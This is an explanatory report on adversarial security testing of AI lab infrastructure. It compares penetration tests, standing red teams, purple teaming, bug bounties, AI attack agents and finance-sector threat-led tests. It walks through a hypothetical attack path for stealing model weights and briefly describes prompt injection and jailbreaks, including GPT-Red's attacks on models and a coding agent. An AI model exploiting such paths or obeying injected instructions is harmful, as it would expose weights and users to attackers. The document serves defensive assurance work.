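# Continuous adversarial testing and periodic red-team assessment of AI lab infrastructure

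## What is tested at an AI lab, and the ways of testing it

Adversarial security testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, do this to the systems in which they train and run those models. They most want to protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. An intruder might also tamper with the weights in place.

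A lab can test periodically, at fixed intervals and often because a certificate or rule requires it, or continuously, meaning all the time or after each important change. The results of a periodic test can go out of date. If a lab passes a penetration test in January and has rebuilt much of its training cluster by June, some of the machines and permissions that the testers attacked no longer exist, and nobody has attacked their replacements. Even the unchanged parts may be weaker than they were. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales, points out that technology that was secure when installed can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability. The same guidance recommends a new penetration test after any significant change, which could mean many tests at a large lab. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era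 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reworked the shared services, standing privileges and internal boundaries of its research environment over a few weeks.

### The systems, and one path through them

A lab's infrastructure consists of its clusters, cloud accounts, code and build systems, identity systems, staff devices and serving systems. IBM's *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists the parts that a researcher uses directly: a notebook environment for writing and running experiments, rented cloud computers that do the computation, storage for each run's outputs (including weights), and a model registry.

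Large labs put several layers of control around these parts. OpenAI, for example, built its research environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using Kubernetes to distribute jobs across a cluster and Microsoft's Entra ID to check who is logging in. *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, in the trade publication Maginative, reports that an in-house tool gives researchers the least access they need, for a limited time. It also reports that several people must approve infrastructure changes before the build system, which turns code into running software, carries them out. Passwords and keys are kept in a separate key-management service, and unreleased weights have extra controls, according to the same article. The identity layer matters most here because it controls access to everything else. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access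 Platform* says this layer protects weights, customer data and critical systems across multiple cloud environments.

An attack on such a lab could begin with an engineer who has no permission to read the weights. Suppose the engineer's laptop runs an old version of some media software. An attacker exploits a known flaw in it to take control of the laptop and, because the engineer is already logged in, can make requests to the identity system as that engineer. The attacker then finds that the engineer can change the settings of an automated account, and that somebody once gave this account access to weight storage to get a job finished. Through that account, the attacker reads the weight files and starts to copy them out.

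The first step has a precedent in the breach of the password-manager company LastPass, which started with a flaw in a media package on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, cites the case. The last step is made harder by the size of a leading model's weights, which run to terabytes. RAND treats this size as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice or block.

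Security staff call this kind of chain an attack path, meaning a series of weaknesses that leads from the attacker's starting point to the target. None of the weaknesses in the example is a disaster alone, and a tester hired to examine only the storage system might have found nothing wrong with it. A path's exposure time runs from when it opens until somebody closes it. If the careless permission dates from March and the next test is the following January, the path stays open for ten months, even if the testers find it at once and the lab fixes it the same day. Remediation means closing the path and checking that the fix works in the running system.

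### Attack routes and attackers

The laptop path uses only a few of the possible attack routes. RAND's study lists 38, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access-control system, and going around it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. The other five cover flaws specific to AI software, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or extortion of staff. The most extreme routes are armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found real cases of attackers using the great majority of the routes. Strong defences in one category do little to protect against attacks in another, since a lab with perfect software can still employ someone who takes a bribe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,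 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that applies the same framework to a lab's research ideas, notes that a real campaign typically chains several routes from different categories.

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" by people, time, money and prior access, and defines a security level (SL) to match each one:

- SL1 is a system that can likely stop amateurs, up to about one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000.
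- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, up to about one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates, on the scale of ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money but already have access.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which might put 100 specialists and $10 million into a year's work and draw on state powers such as the interception of communications.
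- SL5 is a system for which one could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

The wording is justifiably more cautious at the higher levels. The levels rest on the judgement of about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The levels are much more useful as a shared vocabulary for describing attackers than as a measurement of anyone's defences.

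The vocabulary is still useful for showing what a test would miss. Eight of the 38 routes are probably infeasible for the three weaker kinds of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger kinds. A test that imitates a criminal gang would not cover those eight. RAND scored each route by the chance that a single operation succeeds, so a lab that many groups attack is more likely to be breached than the scores suggest.

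### The methods

The oldest and most common method is the penetration test, a time-limited attempt by hired testers to find and exploit weaknesses in named systems. It goes further than a vulnerability scan, which uses software to look for known flaws. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces the definition by NIST, the US standards agency, under which a test can establish how well a system resists attack "within specified constraints", including time, resources and skills. The UK government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, shows how some of these constraints arise. The client and testers settle the dates, whether the testers may try to deceive staff, and whether outside suppliers consent. The client may list the testers' network addresses as trusted so that nobody mistakes the test for a real attack. Afterwards the testers report how severe each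 weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which sets standards for testers of government systems, compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's.

A red-team exercise is a simulated attack with a specific goal, such as copying a model's weights, and it also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as an attempt "reflecting real-world conditions". The attackers may use email, telephone calls or conversation as well as technical flaws, according to the control text on ATO Pathways, a compliance website. Penetration tests or red-team exercises that a lab orders at fixed intervals are periodic assessments.

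A standing red team is a permanent team whose job is to attack its own organisation. Its members don't have to relearn the network for each test, and they can retest a weakness after it is repaired. Outside testers can also work without a fixed end date. OpenAI, for example, uses the security firm SpecterOps for what it calls "continuous adversarial red teaming" of its infrastructure.

In purple teaming, attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together to improve detection. The attackers carry out one technique at a time, such as using a stolen login, and both sides check whether it triggered an alert. If it didn't, the defenders change the detection rule and the attackers repeat the technique. The journalist Graham Turner reports in *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers* that the NCSC recommends such exercises partly because they help an organisation understand what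 testers found and make sure somebody fixes it.

Breach-and-attack simulation (BAS) software automates part of this work by repeatedly running harmless versions of known attack techniques and recording which ones the defences block or detect. At a lab, it might try every night to send a large dummy file out of the storage network. RAND's list of measures for SL4 includes a very similar test, "automated weight exfiltration attempts".

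An infrastructure bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in a lab's systems. The lab publishes rules on what they may attack, but it cannot choose who takes part or when.

The newest method is the AI attack agent, an AI model used to find and exploit weaknesses in a network or program with little human direction. Unlike BAS software, which follows a script, an agent can choose its next step based on what it has just found. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" in which agents continuously find, confirm and fix flaws. OpenAI's accompanying playbook describes a use closer to the laptop example, in which models automate tests of whether workloads and networks are properly isolated from one another.

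The table shows the usual arrangement for each method. Contracts and house rules vary a good deal.

| Method | Who attacks | How often | Scope | Do the defenders know? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Hired testers | Once, or at fixed intervals | Systems named in advance | Usually | A report that ranks weaknesses by severity |
| Red-team exercise | Hired or in-house team | At intervals, often for weeks at a time | Any permitted route to an agreed goal | Usually only a few managers | An account of the attack path and of what the defenders noticed |
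| Standing red team | Permanent staff | All year | The whole organisation, target by target | They know of the team, seldom of the timing | A stream of findings, and retests of repairs |
| Purple teaming | Attackers and defenders jointly | In sessions | A chosen list of techniques | Yes | Better detection rules |
| Breach-and-attack simulation | Software | Daily, or more often | Known techniques, wherever the lab installs the software | Usually | A log of what the defences blocked, detected or missed |
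| Infrastructure bug bounty | Outside researchers | Always open, with uneven effort | Systems that the published rules allow | They know of the offer, not of each attempt | Reports of single flaws |
| AI attack agent | An AI model | On demand, or all the time | Code and networks open to the agent | Depends on the set-up | Suspected flaws, sometimes with working attacks or repairs |

### Assurance, compliance and monitoring

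The purpose of these methods is to give a lab assurance. The most useful definition in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim has been or will be met. A lab's claim also needs to specify an attacker and a period, so assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system resists that attacker over that period. The January report might support the claim that three skilled testers with four weeks could not get from a staff laptop to the weights as the cluster was set up in January. It can't show that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service in June, though a customer or minister who hears that the lab "passed" may well think it does.

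Compliance means meeting a written set of requirements. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, RAND identifies four elements of a working regime: capable leadership and institutions, requirements, verification, and enforcement. Compliance can produce assurance if the requirements are good and compliance is verified honestly. But a lab can meet a requirement for a yearly penetration test by ordering one with a narrow scope, and learn very little from it. RAND's list of dozens of measures for SL3 includes compliance with a NIST standard and penetration testing as separate entries.

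Monitoring also differs from testing, although it too runs all the time. Monitoring means watching real activity for signs of trouble, whereas testing means creating the trouble on purpose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal for January 2027 of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI models to search them for threats. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity by its models. Even with such monitoring, a month without alerts could mean that nobody broke in or that somebody did and no alarm went off. A red team can copy a dummy file out of storage to check whether the lab's alarms would catch at least that theft.

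### Testing infrastructure and testing models

At an AI lab, "red-teaming" usually means trying to make a model misbehave, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions. NIST's definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", covers both this and attacks on the surrounding computers, so it doesn't distinguish the two. They require different skills and lead to different repairs. A lab responds to a successful jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a filter, and to a successful attack path by removing a permission or rebuilding part of a network. A model could refuse every harmful request even if half the company could read the storage account that held its weights.

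Anthropic's roadmap goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 2027 is part of its work on safeguards against misuse, though it is easy to mistake for infrastructure testing. Anthropic wants this red-teaming to outperform its own bug bounty for jailbreaks, which has hundreds of participants. Protecting the model weights falls under a separate security goal, which is to complete a strong majority of a list of hardening measures by July 2027.

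The other is GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the model specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model which reads them obeys the attacker. In one comparison, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. These effects are large, but they concern how a model treats text and give no evidence about whether an intruder could reach the weights.

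The line blurs where models act as agents with access to real systems. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which combines a model with ordinary software, in a joint project that OpenAI describes as a first step into new territory. RAND includes "prompt-triggered code execution" among its 38 routes. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. If a lab's own engineers run such an agent inside the network, a poisoned file could do for an attacker what the outdated media software did in the laptop example, making prompt injection the first step in an attack path.

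## The case for periodic independent assessment

One reason to bring in outside testers periodically is that they are more independent than a lab's own staff. An engineer who built the lab's identity system knows which parts of it nobody should be able to reach, and is unlikely to spend a week trying to reach them. A colleague on the security team may be more suspicious, but answers to the same executives and has to keep working with the engineer. Hired testers don't design or maintain the system, so they have little to lose by reporting flaws that embarrass its builders.

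A fixed engagement also concentrates testers' effort. In the EU's mandatory tests of large financial firms, the standard outside team has at least a manager and two testers, and the attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If all three work full time, they spend at least 36 person-weeks on a few targets. In-house security staff would struggle to set aside that much time because they also have to answer alerts and review launches.

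Periodic independent assessment also makes companies easier to compare. When many firms take the same kind of test, a board can ask why its company did worse than its rivals, a customer can ask two suppliers for the same document, and a regulator can look for weaknesses that a whole industry shares. An in-house red team's findings are hard to compare with anyone else's because they depend heavily on what the team chose to attack. A company also can't easily cancel a test in a busy quarter if somebody else has set the date.

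The obvious weakness of this view is that hired testers, though independent of the engineers, depend on the company for payment and may want its business again. The strongest version of the view therefore calls for an overseer with no stake in the result, such as a regulator.

### One engagement, from scope to retest

Suppose a lab hires three testers for four weeks to find out whether somebody who controls a staff laptop could steal the weights. The lab and the testers first agree on the scope: a goal (copying a dummy file the lab has placed beside the real weights), a starting point (an ordinary engineer's laptop and account) and a list of systems the testers may touch. Starting on the laptop saves the weeks it might take to trick an employee, but the test won't measure how well employees resist such tricks.

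The rules of engagement define how the testers may behave. The lab might forbid them to open the real weight files or disturb a running training job. It might also give them a number to call if something breaks, and tell only a few managers that the test is happening. The testers also need permission to test every system in scope. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide to security tests of British financial firms, warns that testers without this permission could breach the Computer Misuse Act.

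Reconnaissance comes next. From outside, the testers read job advertisements and social media for the names of staff and software. From the laptop, they list the accounts and groups the engineer can see, the automated accounts whose settings the engineer can change, and the storage each of those accounts can open. In the laptop example, they would notice the automated account with forgotten access to the weights at this stage.

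The testers then try to exploit what they have found by changing the account's settings, running a job under its name, opening the dummy file and copying it out in small pieces. They record the time of each step so that the defenders can later compare it with their logs. If they stopped after finding the careless permission, nobody would learn whether another control, such as a limit on outgoing traffic, would have prevented the theft.

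The report describes the attack path, with evidence for each step and a suggested fix. A good one also lists what the testers tried without success and what they didn't try, because otherwise a reader can't tell a strong control from an untested one. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources.

Finally, after the lab removes the permission, the testers repeat the attack. This retest is easy to drop when the budget runs out, but it is the only step that shows whether the engagement made the lab safer.

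### What the certificates require

Companies often order tests to obtain or keep a certificate, so the wording of the certification schemes matters. Two of four common schemes require a penetration test.

| Scheme | Penetration test required? | Interval | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirement 11.4 | Yes | At least every 12 months, and after any significant change | Qualified staff or outsiders, organisationally independent |
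| SOC 2 Type 2 | No | None for tests; the audit covers a stated period, often 6 to 12 months | The company decides |
| ISO 27001 | No | None for tests; the certificate runs for three years, with yearly audits in between | The company decides |
| FedRAMP Rev5, moderate and high levels | Yes | At least every 12 months | An independent assessor |

PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's standard for protecting card data. Version 4.0.1 is the only one in force, and all its new requirements have been mandatory since March 31, 2025, according to Software Secured's *PCI DSS Pentesting Guide*. The standard requires penetration tests from inside the company's network (WithPCI, *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*) and from outside it (WithPCI, *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*). "External" refers to where the attack starts, not who employs the tester, so a company can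 meet the most explicit testing duty of the four without hiring an outsider.

The standard is stricter about retesting and about segmentation, the barriers that isolate card data from the rest of the network. Companies must fix exploitable weaknesses and then test again to verify the fix, as Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)* explains. Merchants must test segmentation at least once a year. Service providers must test it at least every six months and after any change to the barriers, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

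A SOC 2 Type 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period. Security Arsenal notes that SOC 2, unlike PCI DSS, does not explicitly require penetration testing. The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration tests only as one of several ways a company may evaluate its controls. But if a company lists a yearly test among its own controls, the auditor will check that the test took place. ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing security risks. It requires the company to address technical vulnerabilities and audit itself at planned intervals, but the company can use methods other than penetration testing.

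FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Its Rev5 rules adopt NIST's penetration-testing control, CA-8, and add red-team exercises at the moderate and high levels. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence.

A customer who sees SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on a lab's website can conclude that an outsider examined the lab's controls, but not that anyone tested them with an attack. PCI DSS and FedRAMP do require such a test, but it may not cover the model weights. PCI DSS applies to the systems around card data and FedRAMP to the service a company offers to government, so a research cluster holding unreleased models could easily fall outside both.

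### Threat-led tests in finance

Financial regulators have developed a much more demanding kind of periodic test. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have run CBEST since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2018 with the TIBER-EU framework. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now legally requires such tests of large banks, insurers, exchanges and other firms that regulators select. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and its technical rules set out what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU details how to run one. Firms must complete a test at least every three years, though regulators can change the interval.

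The case for these tests rests partly on criticisms of ordinary penetration testing. A penetration test often examines one system in isolation, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) points out, whereas a serious attacker would exploit a company's people and procedures as well as its technology.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding rules for testing under DORA. The authority first notifies the firm that it must run a test. The firm appoints a small control team to manage the test and, within six months, submits a scope that names the critical functions to attack. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve the scope.

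Before any attack, an outside threat intelligence company studies which groups might target the firm, how they work, and what they could discover about the firm's staff and systems. It then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one may be based on a possible future threat rather than a known one. In CBEST, the intelligence company and the testers must always consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers. CBEST allows about ten weeks for this phase, compared with about four in the EU.

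The attack runs for at least 12 weeks on live systems, without the defenders' knowledge. If they knew, they would probably be more alert than usual, making the firm look more secure than it is. The control team uses a code name, and if somebody detects the attack and raises the alarm, the team stops the response from escalating. Live testing can crash systems and lose data, which is one reason the rules require experienced testers. The manager of an outside team needs at least five years' experience and the other testers at least two.

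Three testers with 12 weeks are a much smaller force than the ten-person criminal syndicate in RAND's SL3. The rules partly make up for this by allowing "leg-ups". If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a password or a foothold on an internal network so they can attempt the next stage. A leg-up substitutes for the time and resources a real attacker might have, but it doesn't show whether such an attacker would have got past that obstacle.

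When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. Within ten weeks, the testers and defenders replay the attack step by step, then hold a purple-teaming exercise on the weaknesses it exposed and anything the testers had no chance to try. This addresses a common complaint that outside testers deliver a report and disappear. The firm must also produce a remediation plan that gives the root cause of each finding, the planned repair, when it should be finished and who is responsible. CBEST ends with a review workshop and a similar plan, and the regulator then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

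Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. Under DORA, the authority attests only that the firm ran the test according to the rules, so a firm could receive the attestation even if the testers reached every target.

An average CBEST project lasts nine to 12 months, and the ECB says its norm is one test every three years because of the resources and cost involved. DORA lets some firms use their own testers, with the authority's approval, if every third test uses external ones. A firm that tested every three years and used its own testers whenever allowed would face outside attackers once in nine years. The intelligence company must always be external.

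### What the Bank of England keeps finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers succeeded with 469 attack tactics. Most of the weaknesses it describes are ordinary. Firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured machines, weak passwords, and staff who kept login details in spreadsheets and open file shares. Some gave administrators and automated accounts far more access than they needed, or failed to separate development systems from live ones. Some had poorly tuned monitoring that missed early signs of attack or data leaving the network, or helpdesks that didn't properly check who was calling.

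This list closely matches the laptop example. None of these weaknesses is specific to banking, so AI labs probably have some of them too.

The same problems also seem to persist from year to year. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the British regulators as writing that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. The Bank of England partly blames quick repairs that leave underlying causes in place, such as poor records of a firm's equipment. The published results combine different firms without naming them, so they can't show whether any one firm made the same mistake twice. This makes them weak evidence against periodic testing, even though basic problems remain after a decade of demanding tests. The results do suggest that skilled outsiders still find serious weaknesses in some of the most closely supervised companies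 in the world.

Firms assessed themselves more favorably, rating the maturity of their own threat-intelligence work above target in every area in the same set of tests. A firm can score well on gathering intelligence and still have weak passwords, so a board that saw only the self-ratings would have a poor idea of how its company would fare in an attack. The regulators could also compare the 13 cases and publish the common findings only because every firm went through the same procedure.

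### Anthropic's audits and tests

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest account of periodic assessment at an AI lab. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that the company activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The security safeguards aim to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet that goal. These include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights.

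Anthropic held four certificates at the time, all of which required audits: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (which covers the management of AI systems) and CSA STAR Level 2 (which covers cloud security). Separately, outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic credits them with "important suggestions" for improving it. This is some evidence that outsiders noticed things the designers had missed, but Anthropic doesn't name the suggestions or the controls it changed as a result, so a reader can't judge whether the auditors found serious flaws or minor ones.

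The auditors examined a design. Anthropic also hires outside penetration testers and red-teamers to carry out simulated attacks on its working systems, both to check that its safeguards work and to find weaknesses it has overlooked. It runs a bug bounty for the same purpose. Partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including their own penetration tests.

Anthropic also planned to bring in outside experts more often for risk assessment, auditing and penetration testing. It gave neither the old frequency nor the new one, but the plan suggests that it thought the existing intervals were too long. The same list included shortening the time between when a risk appears and when it is treated, and reducing exceptions to its controls. More frequent outside testing would help shorten that time only if the company could also fix problems faster.

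Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective May 2025, commits the company to developing plans for auditing its security programme and reporting the findings to management. The company expects the plans to include independent checks of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of controls, and "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by renowned red-teamers. This describes well what advocates of periodic assessment want, particularly the broad scope. The timing is fairly loose, since "periodic" could mean every six months or every three years. The only firm interval nearby is a requirement to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, which the company could meet without a new red-team attack on its systems.

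### Who decides the scope

Critics object that the customer who pays for a test also negotiates what the testers may attack. A lab that is nervous about its weight storage can exclude it from the test, shorten the engagement or ban the techniques most likely to succeed, and still tell the public that independent experts tested its security. The objection seems correct to me for ordinary penetration tests, and nothing in SOC 2 or ISO 27001 would prevent a lab from limiting a test in these ways.

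Threat-led testing offers a fairly strong reply. In CBEST, the regulator proposes which business services the testers should attack. The firm then suggests the systems that support those services, but it must justify its choice, and the test must cover each service end to end unless all parties agree otherwise. Testers who suspect that the firm has manipulated the test must report it to the regulator. The Bank of England's examples of manipulation include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, tipping off the defenders, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a favourable result. Under DORA, the firm chooses the functions to be tested, but the authority can reject the scope, the scenarios or the testers. If a bank breaks the rules, the ECB can make it repeat the test or withhold its attestation.

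Regulators have also considered the risk that testers grow too comfortable with a client. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change provider between tests, and its supervisors will ask firms that haven't to explain why.

Independent assessment still has limits. Physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic may fall outside a CBEST test, and testers must stay within the law, so they can't blackmail an employee as a foreign intelligence service might. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard similarly excludes state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company, and insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. Even if a test designed around that standard went perfectly, it might provide no assurance against either group.

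The larger difficulty for AI labs is that the reply works only if somebody outside the company has the power to reject a test's scope. Public authorities can adopt TIBER-EU for other industries, so the method could transfer. A lab that commissions its own test can copy the threat intelligence, the secrecy and the 12-week attack, and would probably learn a lot from them. It could also ask a major customer or a committee of its board to approve the scope. But unlike a bank's regulator, neither could easily force the lab to include a system it wanted to leave out.

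## The case for standing red teams, purple teaming and bug bounties

A bank that runs a 12-week attack every three years, the minimum under the EU's rules, has authorised attackers on its network less than 8% of the time. Real attackers can strike at any time, so people who favour standing red teams want authorised attacks to happen in ordinary weeks, when nobody has prepared for them.

Advocates of standing red teams also argue that attackers need time to learn a network. Hired testers on a four-week engagement may spend the first week working out what the automated accounts do, and they leave soon after they understand the network. A state group with a year would get well past that stage, and so does a permanent team. Its members learn which storage account holds forgotten copies of the weights, who approves access requests without reading them, and which fixes were later undone. In *The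 Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, counts this "home-field knowledge" among the defenders' few structural advantages, but adds that they have to use it before an intruder learns the same things.

Both arguments are plausible, but there are few measurements to support them. Most of the public evidence is companies' descriptions of their own teams, and these rarely include results.

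### How a standing red team works

GitLab, which runs a platform where programmers store code and build software, describes its red team in unusual detail. It has to protect code, build and cloud systems similar to an AI lab's. The team began in July 2019 with three engineers and a manager. At first they searched openly for exposed cloud resources and leaked passwords, but four years later the team ran most of its operations in secret.

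A red-team operation starts with choosing an attacker to imitate. At an AI lab, this might be a gang that wants to sell the model weights or an engineer about to leave for a rival. GitLab's red team chooses the attacker with the company's threat-intelligence staff, according to *How the Red Team Operates*. Google's AI red team decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out the steps of the attack (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). Some of its attacks on AI systems require access inside the company, so Google's traditional red team may first break into an internal system to open a path to the AI pipelines.

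GitLab's *Stealth operations* (2023) describes one red-team exercise. The team picked a group that had been in the news for attacking similar organisations, and spent most of three months studying it and building tools to imitate it. A volunteer from outside the security department, who knew about the exercise, then visited a fake download page and installed a doctored copy of a popular desktop program. The red team used the program to take control of the laptop, then stole browser cookies and used them to act as the volunteer on sites where that person was already logged in. This set off an alert, and the incident-response staff contained the attack and traced it back to its entry point.

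The first half of the laptop example looks much like this. Here the defenders caught it, but because a volunteer knew the plan, the exercise couldn't test whether employees would trust the page.

GitLab's covert red-team operations usually last three to six months and often end when the defenders detect something significant, but some have no end date. If the defenders catch the red team during an open-ended operation, the team regroups, changes its tactics and continues towards the same goal, according to GitLab's *Red Team Stealth Operations*. Hired testers could do this only if their contract let them continue.

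When red-team exercises are secret, employees who notice something odd will ask whether it is the red team. GitLab's team refuses to confirm or deny it, because otherwise people would get into the habit of asking instead of investigating. A few designated staff can check through a private channel, which stops an exercise from disrupting live systems or drawing in outside parties.

In exercises that focus on detection, Google lets its defenders look up the red team's actions at any time, so that they don't spend hours on a friendly attack while a real one is under way. Other exercises test the whole process of finding, isolating and ejecting an intruder. A lab with a small response team has good reason to do the same lookups, but if it ran only detection exercises, it wouldn't learn how long it takes to eject an intruder.

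Attacking live systems also calls for limits. Microsoft has full-time red teams that attack the production infrastructure of its Azure cloud without warning engineering or operations staff. They don't deliberately target customers' data, and Microsoft says they never interrupt the service. Google's teams may attack only what its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, and they may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They use synthetic accounts instead of real customer accounts. They also log every action, which helps defenders tell the exercise from a real intrusion and shows afterwards what they missed. If an AI lab on a rented cloud copied Google's ownership rule, its red team could never test the provider's part of the system.

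The red team's own infrastructure is also a risk. GitLab exempts its team's cloud accounts and virtual machines from standard security monitoring so that defenders don't see attacks being prepared. An intruder who got into those accounts would also escape that monitoring.

After an operation, the red team has to persuade other people to make changes. Microsoft's red team and defenders share everything with each other after every breach. GitLab's red team writes its reports in plain language for the whole company. After a covert operation, it also meets security leaders and the heads of the teams involved for 45 to 60 minutes, partly to confirm who owns each recommendation. It then tracks the share of recommendations that those teams adopt.

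Microsoft measures how long its red team takes to compromise a first system and then to gain full control. If the time to full control rose from two days to three weeks, the defences would probably have improved, although the team might instead have lost its most skilled member.

### OpenAI and SpecterOps

OpenAI has an internal red team and an open-ended arrangement with SpecterOps. In March 2025 it announced that SpecterOps was simulating attacks across OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. The breadth matters because the path in the laptop example runs from the corporate environment into cloud storage. SpecterOps specialises in this kind of problem and makes BloodHound, a program that maps how permissions in an identity system combine into attack paths.

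Neither company has said much about the work since. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (June 2026) mentions it in one sentence, as something that predates the firm's own AI research programme. In August 2026, Clint Gibler of OpenAI and Robby Winchester of SpecterOps spoke at the Black Hat security conference in a discussion that CyberWire published as *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026). Gibler said that OpenAI's internal red team places AI attack agents at different points in the company's environment and has them try to break rules that should always hold, for example that one part of the network can never reach a certain database.

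These statements show that attacks are continuous and roughly where they occur. They omit the number of attacks, what the attackers reached and how quickly the defenders noticed. They also don't name the research clusters that hold unreleased weights, though "cloud" may well include them.

SpecterOps and OpenAI have closer ties than a bank and its testers usually do. SpecterOps works with OpenAI to train models in security skills, and it belongs to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders OpenAI's most capable security models. These ties give SpecterOps some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Working together for a long time probably makes SpecterOps better at attacking OpenAI, but it reduces the independence that the Bank of England protects by urging firms to change testers.

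### One technique through the purple-team cycle

A covert operation may run for months and use a dozen techniques, and afterwards it can be hard to tell why the defenders missed one of them. Purple teaming isolates a single technique. In its first purple team exercise, GitLab replayed a leaked access token, which works like a password, to see whether its alerts and logs would reveal someone using valid credentials to move around its systems.

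An AI lab could do the same with a stolen cloud credential, such as the key an automated account uses to start training jobs. Following GitLab's workflow, attackers and defenders would first agree which intruder to imitate and write down what they expect to happen. The invented runs in this table show how the session might then go.

| Run | What the attackers do | What the defenders see | What they change |
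|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the key from a rented computer outside the lab to list the storage and read a dummy file | Log entries for the listing, none for the file read; no alert | Turn on logging of file reads |
| 2 | Repeat run 1 | Log entries for both actions; no alert | Add an alert for any use of this key from outside the cluster |
| 3 | Repeat run 1 | An alert after six minutes | Save the attack as a script |
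| 4 | Use the key from a machine inside the cluster | Log entries; no alert | Add an alert when the account reads storage it has never read before |

The gap in the first run is common. Amazon's cloud, for instance, doesn't record individual file reads unless the customer turns that on. A lab could therefore write a good detection rule that never fires because the event that should trigger it isn't logged.

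The third run looks like a success, but six minutes may be too long. Gibler pointed out at Black Hat that some cloud logs arrive only about every five minutes, and that an AI agent can do a lot of damage in between. The fourth run shows that the new rule catches an intruder who uses the key from their own machine but misses one who uses it from a compromised machine in the cluster, as the attacker in the laptop example might.

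At the end, the two teams record the date, the technique, the result before and after each change, and the delay. Saving the attack as a script lets the lab repeat it later to check that the detection rule still works, since a rule can stop working when somebody renames an account or moves a log. Meta's *TTPForge*, a free tool built by members of the company's security teams, packages attacks this way. One of its stated goals is to let defenders measure their detection accurately.

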